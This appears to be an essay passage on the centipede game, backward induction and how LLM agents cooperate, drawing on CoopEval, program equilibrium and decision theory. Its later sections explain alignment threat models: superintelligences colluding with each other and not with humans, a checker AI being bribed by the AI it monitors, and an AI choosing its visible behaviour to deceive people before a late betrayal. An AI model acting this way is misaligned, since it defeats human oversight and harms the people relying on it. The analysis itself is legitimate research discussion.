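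The points are also hypothetical, although the prompts in the centipede tests described them as determining both players' earnings. A Grandmaster who passed at the American tournaments risked real dollars, but a model such as GPT-5.1 has no money at stake whether it passes or stops. Its choice shows how it responds to a description of the game and doesn't measure a sacrifice.

Small changes in wording can alter the results. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied small, openly available models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the reasoning models tended to favour immediate gains. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation. Those models could evidently cooperate when it was to their advantage, but had not been treating the long-run total as their goal. Since one sentence can have this effect,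 we can infer little from a model's behaviour under the original prompt about how it would behave under other instructions.

Researchers also have to be clear about what information the model is given. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake in its first version, which had treated cooperation in a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma as a departure from backward induction. The prompts had included the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so there was no known last round from which to reason backward. The models cooperated in roughly nine rounds out of ten, right up to the fifteenth.

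Even a careful test may soon be out of date. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation in Affonso's games fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. All three developers in the table above have released newer models since these tests. Because past changes went in both directions, the old results can't safely be used to predict how the new models would play.

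## What would follow for highly capable AI agents?

Tests on older models are a poor guide to much more capable ones, so a prediction about those has to rely mostly on theory. The gloomiest prediction applies the case for stopping at node 1 directly to AI: agents that reason perfectly would each foresee the other's last move, and cooperation based on trust would unravel before it began. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, seem not to have used the chess experiments to argue this. The prediction is an inference from the theory of backward induction, and it needs four premises:

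- Each agent wants only its own payoff.
- Everyone knows which move is the last.
- Each agent is certain that the others reason as it does, and that they are certain of this too.
- No agent can bind itself to a later choice.

### Do capable agents want only their own payoff?

A good reasoner that cares enough about its partner's winnings will still pass at every node. But selfishness may be a fair assumption for many AI agents, because a company that sends one to negotiate will probably tell it to get the best deal for the company. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly told each model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma with prices from $2 to $5, and a trust game in which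 one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected even with reasoning turned off, so less reasoning doesn't necessarily make a newer model more cooperative.

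If selfish instructions are common and newer models follow them this closely, cooperation between AI agents can't rely much on goodwill, so the other three premises matter more.

### When nobody knows which move is last

AI agents that interact repeatedly may not know which interaction will be the last. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In their repeated version, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

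Suppose an agent's partner will cooperate until the agent defects, and then defect for good. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 10 points on average. If it defects immediately, it earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four later rounds it can expect, for a total of 7. Cooperating is better whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

Better reasoning can help agents cooperate. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents in games with no last round. Under certain assumptions, he proved that agents who learn their opponents' strategies and plan for future rounds will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which can include cooperation. Agents who only predict and respond to the opponent's next move generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future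 rewards. Kang reports that simulations with copies of a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, agreed with the theory. But his theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two agents who always defect are also in equilibrium.

Cooperation also unravels when the end is uncertain, if everyone knows the latest round that could be played. Suppose two agents know that their operators will shut them down after at most 100 rounds, but not exactly when. If they use backward induction from round 100, they will still defect from the start, as they would if the length were fixed. A planned replacement date for an AI system could have this effect, at least if the agents were certain of each other's reasoning.

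### How certain can one AI be about another?

In the 2008 blog post *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined humanity playing exactly 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an AI that values only paperclips, with human lives at stake. By backward induction, both sides should defect in every round, and Yudkowsky asked whether readers really thought this was rational.

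One reader answered that it was, but said the situation could never arise because neither side could perfectly know the other's goals, or even its own. Another pointed out that a single act of cooperation would disprove the supposed common knowledge, much as Binmore had argued. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if both players were superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people, and neither saw a realistic chance that the other was stupid.

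Even then, an agent could be sure of its opponent's intelligence and still doubt its goals, instructions or willingness to gamble. Two copies of one model would know a great deal about each other, but the centipede tests with human preference profiles showed that a change in the prompt can change whether the same model stops or passes.

This doubt doesn't have to lead to cooperation. An agent in the six-node game has reason to pass if it thinks the chance that its partner will pass too is greater than one in seven, but a very capable agent might have good evidence, perhaps from thousands of earlier games, that the chance is lower. Greater capability could make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what agents learn about each other.

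### Contracts and mediators

If agents can make binding promises, reasoning backward can lead them to pass rather than stop. Suppose the first player in the six-node game commits to paying the second $100 if both pass throughout. At node 6, the second player would then pass, because passing yields $164 and stopping yields $128. At node 5, the first player can stop for $64 or pass and finish with $156. Passing also pays more at every earlier node, so two selfish agents who reason backward would pass from the start. Any promised payment between $64 and $192 gives the same result.

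Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts of this kind in their four games. Each model proposed a set of payments that depended on how everyone played, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could make anyone who defects against a cooperator pay that player 2 points. The defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did.

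The models could also design and vote on a mediator, a set of published rules that determine the move of any player who chooses to delegate. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. An agent then never earns less by delegating than by defecting itself.

The other arrangements were repeated play with the same partner, and a reputation system in which partners changed every round but each model could see what its new partner had done recently. In a fuller version of this system, the models also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

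The scores in the table are averages across the four games. On this scale, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. They didn't calculate this for reputation.

| Arrangement | Even mix of models | After successful models spread |
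|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without repetition, a mediator or a contract, competition eliminated the little cooperation there was. When one of these was in place, competition made cooperation nearly universal, because the models that cooperated under the right conditions also earned the most. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that selfish, strategically capable agents must end up defecting. When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play, and seldom mentioned concern for others.

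The low reputation scores are harder to explain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is possible in equilibrium under every arrangement in the table except partner's-record reputation, for which they prove a slightly weaker result. Where play is repeated, these results require another round to be likely enough. Yet under reputation the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts, so an arrangement that would work for perfect reasoners can evidently fail with real models.

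More basically, someone has to enforce contracts and mediation. The experimenters' software did so in these games, and no model could refuse to pay or tamper with the mediator. A very capable agent outside the laboratory might be able to do either, and then other agents would have little reason to trust its promise. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements, since agents can reject every contract.

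Even a contract that works may be bad for everyone else. Two sellers' agents could use one to keep prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match result.

### Programs that can read each other

Software agents can make commitments in a way that Grandmasters in separate rooms cannot. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's text. Both submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

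When the two programs match, both players get the payoff for mutual cooperation. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects. The player who switched can then get at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, programs can support any outcome of the players' chosen strategies in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to.

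His method also works for the six-node game. Suppose both players submit a program that passes at every node if the other program is identical and stops at its first chance otherwise. The first player gets $256 and the second $64. A first player who switches programs can get no more than $4, because the second player's program will stop at node 2, and a second player who switches gets $1. With these programs, selfish players can cooperate fully in a game with a known end, even if each is certain that the other is rational.

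The weakness is that the programs have to match exactly, so two that behave identically but differ by one space would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the arrangement fragile and proposes a program that doesn't compare texts. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs would each simulate the other, but the small chance of cooperating outright eventually ends the chain of simulations, and both programs cooperate.

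*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. One of its programs cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Both can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that is enough for a proof of mutual cooperation to exist. The programs don't need identical texts, and they won't cooperate with a program that always defects.

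Today's AI models are much harder to read than these programs. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them how it will behave in a negotiation. Two agents could check that their numbers are identical, but they would also have to compare prompts, since different instructions can produce different play. Each would then need assurance that the program it inspected was the one making the decisions. More capable AIs may find ways to do all this, but that is conjecture.

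### Decisions that go together

Agents might also cooperate without reading or signing anything if they reason alike. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same answer. If so, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both should prefer mutual cooperation.

This argument can matter even if the players aren't exact copies. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, if the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, cooperating earns 2*r* on average and defecting earns 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is therefore better if *r* is above 3/4.

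Many decision theorists reject this calculation because the other player's choice does not depend causally on yours, and you earn one more point by defecting whatever that choice is. On their view, a high *r* is good news about the other player but does not give you a reason to cooperate.

Yudkowsky disagrees. In the discussion of his 2008 post, he wrote that he would cooperate with the paperclip AI if he thought it would "one-box" on Newcomb's problem with him as the predictor. In that puzzle, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Someone who one-boxes leaves the smaller prize and treats the prediction as depending on their choice. Yudkowsky would therefore cooperate in all 100 rounds, including the last, with an AI that treated his prediction of it the same way.

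The idea needs some adjustment for the centipede game, because the players aren't in the same position. By the time the second player reaches node 6, the first has no choices left, so stopping for $128 looks better than passing for $64. But if the first player can reliably predict that the second would stop at node 6, the first will stop at node 5 or earlier, and the second will never get the $128. A second player known to pass at node 6 gets $64, more than backward induction would bring.

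Several readers objected that Yudkowsky had no grounds for assuming the AI reasoned as he did. One accepted that identical programs given the same information must make the same choice, but said a realistic paperclip AI would run a different program. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, an essay in defence of linked decisions, answers this kind of objection by arguing that two agents need to share only the part of their reasoning that makes the decision, which is much smaller than a whole mind. That makes a link between their decisions more plausible, but an agent still has to find out whether a particular stranger shares that part.

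Functional decision theory also has a gap. The theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. To compare its options, the agent has to imagine a mathematical function having an output that it doesn't actually have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would happen in that case. Without such a method, it is hard to say how similar two AIs would have to be for this reasoning to apply to them.

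### Would superintelligences leave humans out?

Some alignment writers expect the opposite of unravelling and find it alarming. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that if humanity shared the world with twenty superintelligences that had different goals, the natural equilibrium would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with humans, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. For the same reason, he expects attempts to use one superintelligence to check another to fail. An AI that designs dangerous machines could commit to sharing the proceeds with the AI checking the designs, and the checker could verify the commitment.

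*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* gives a fuller version of this argument. It suggests that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligences would think more alike as they improved and would be able to predict each other. They might also agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of all their goals. Humans couldn't join because they couldn't verify the successor's goals. The AIs would have no reason to help them, since every extra party would reduce the others' shares.

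The essay's main argument doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Powerful parties that hate each other often still combine against weaker ones, as rival colonial powers did. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two such powers against each other. The powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so each soon learns what the tribe has offered and can make the other a better offer. Superintelligences could likewise negotiate with each other much faster than with people.

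Agents that cooperate in these ways need not be kind. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* rejects the idea that agents who reason about linked decisions would be friendly to each other, or that game theory would lead a paperclip-maximizing AI to leave humanity a few stars. Such an AI would cooperate only when doing so produced more paperclips.

These arguments give reasons humans might be unable to join a deal, but they are less convincing as reasons to think the AIs would reach one. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to bargain in sufficiently similar ways. He also distinguishes wanting a deal from agreeing on its terms. In the six-node game, any payment between $64 and $192 from the first player to the second would make full cooperation possible. But if the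 first player has committed to paying no more than $80 and the second to accepting no less than $170, they have no contract, and backward induction again leaves them with a total of $5. Two agents that reason identically could still want different terms because they have different goals.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disagrees, arguing that groups and species with conflicting goals have often reached arrangements short of catastrophe, and that humans and advanced AIs would probably do the same. The colonial example shows that history can support either view. Neither essay establishes how often the stronger side has spared the weaker one, and past conflicts may be a poor guide to parties as unequal as humans and superintelligences.

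The CoopEval results are modest evidence that weaker agents can take part in deals with stronger ones and still gain much less from them. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86, while GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate when it should have. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and GPT-4o scored 0.45. The agents could not break the rules of these deals, so the results don't show that a superintelligence would admit humans to a deal or keep to its terms.

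### What the chess players did with weaker partners

The 2009 laboratory result seems to count against Yudkowsky's prediction, because the chess players stopped more often against each other than against students. If highly capable AIs behaved the same way, they might cooperate more with people than with other AIs. Palacios-Huerta and Volij did not draw this conclusion, and their experiment gives little support for it.

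The chess players couldn't read each other's plans, sign a contract or verify a promise, so their readiness to stop doesn't show what skilled agents would do with these tools, which are the ones Yudkowsky has in mind. The American Grandmasters kept passing without them, to people who were probably chess players too.

Chess players' likely motive for passing to students is also less reassuring than the passing itself. A selfish chess player who expects the student to keep passing can wait until node 5, where he takes $64 and the student gets $16. He passes at the early nodes to enlarge the pot, most of which he intends to take. Some language models already behave similarly in ten-round games, cooperating in many of the early rounds but never in the last.

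The student at least does better in that case than by getting $1 at node 1. But this depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose. If stopping at node 5 still paid the first player $64 but cost the second player $100, a first player who expected the second to keep passing would have the same reasons to pass at nodes 1 and 3. A second player who didn't know about the loss would see two generous moves and have no warning that the first player's third move would cost them $100.

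Applying this to AI is an inference, but it fits a warning in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so they can't establish what it wants just by watching it. A long record of cooperation is weak evidence that a partner will keep cooperating if it expects to gain more from one late betrayal. The record is better evidence if the partner has already had a real chance to profit from betrayal, believed that nobody could retaliate, and still cooperated.
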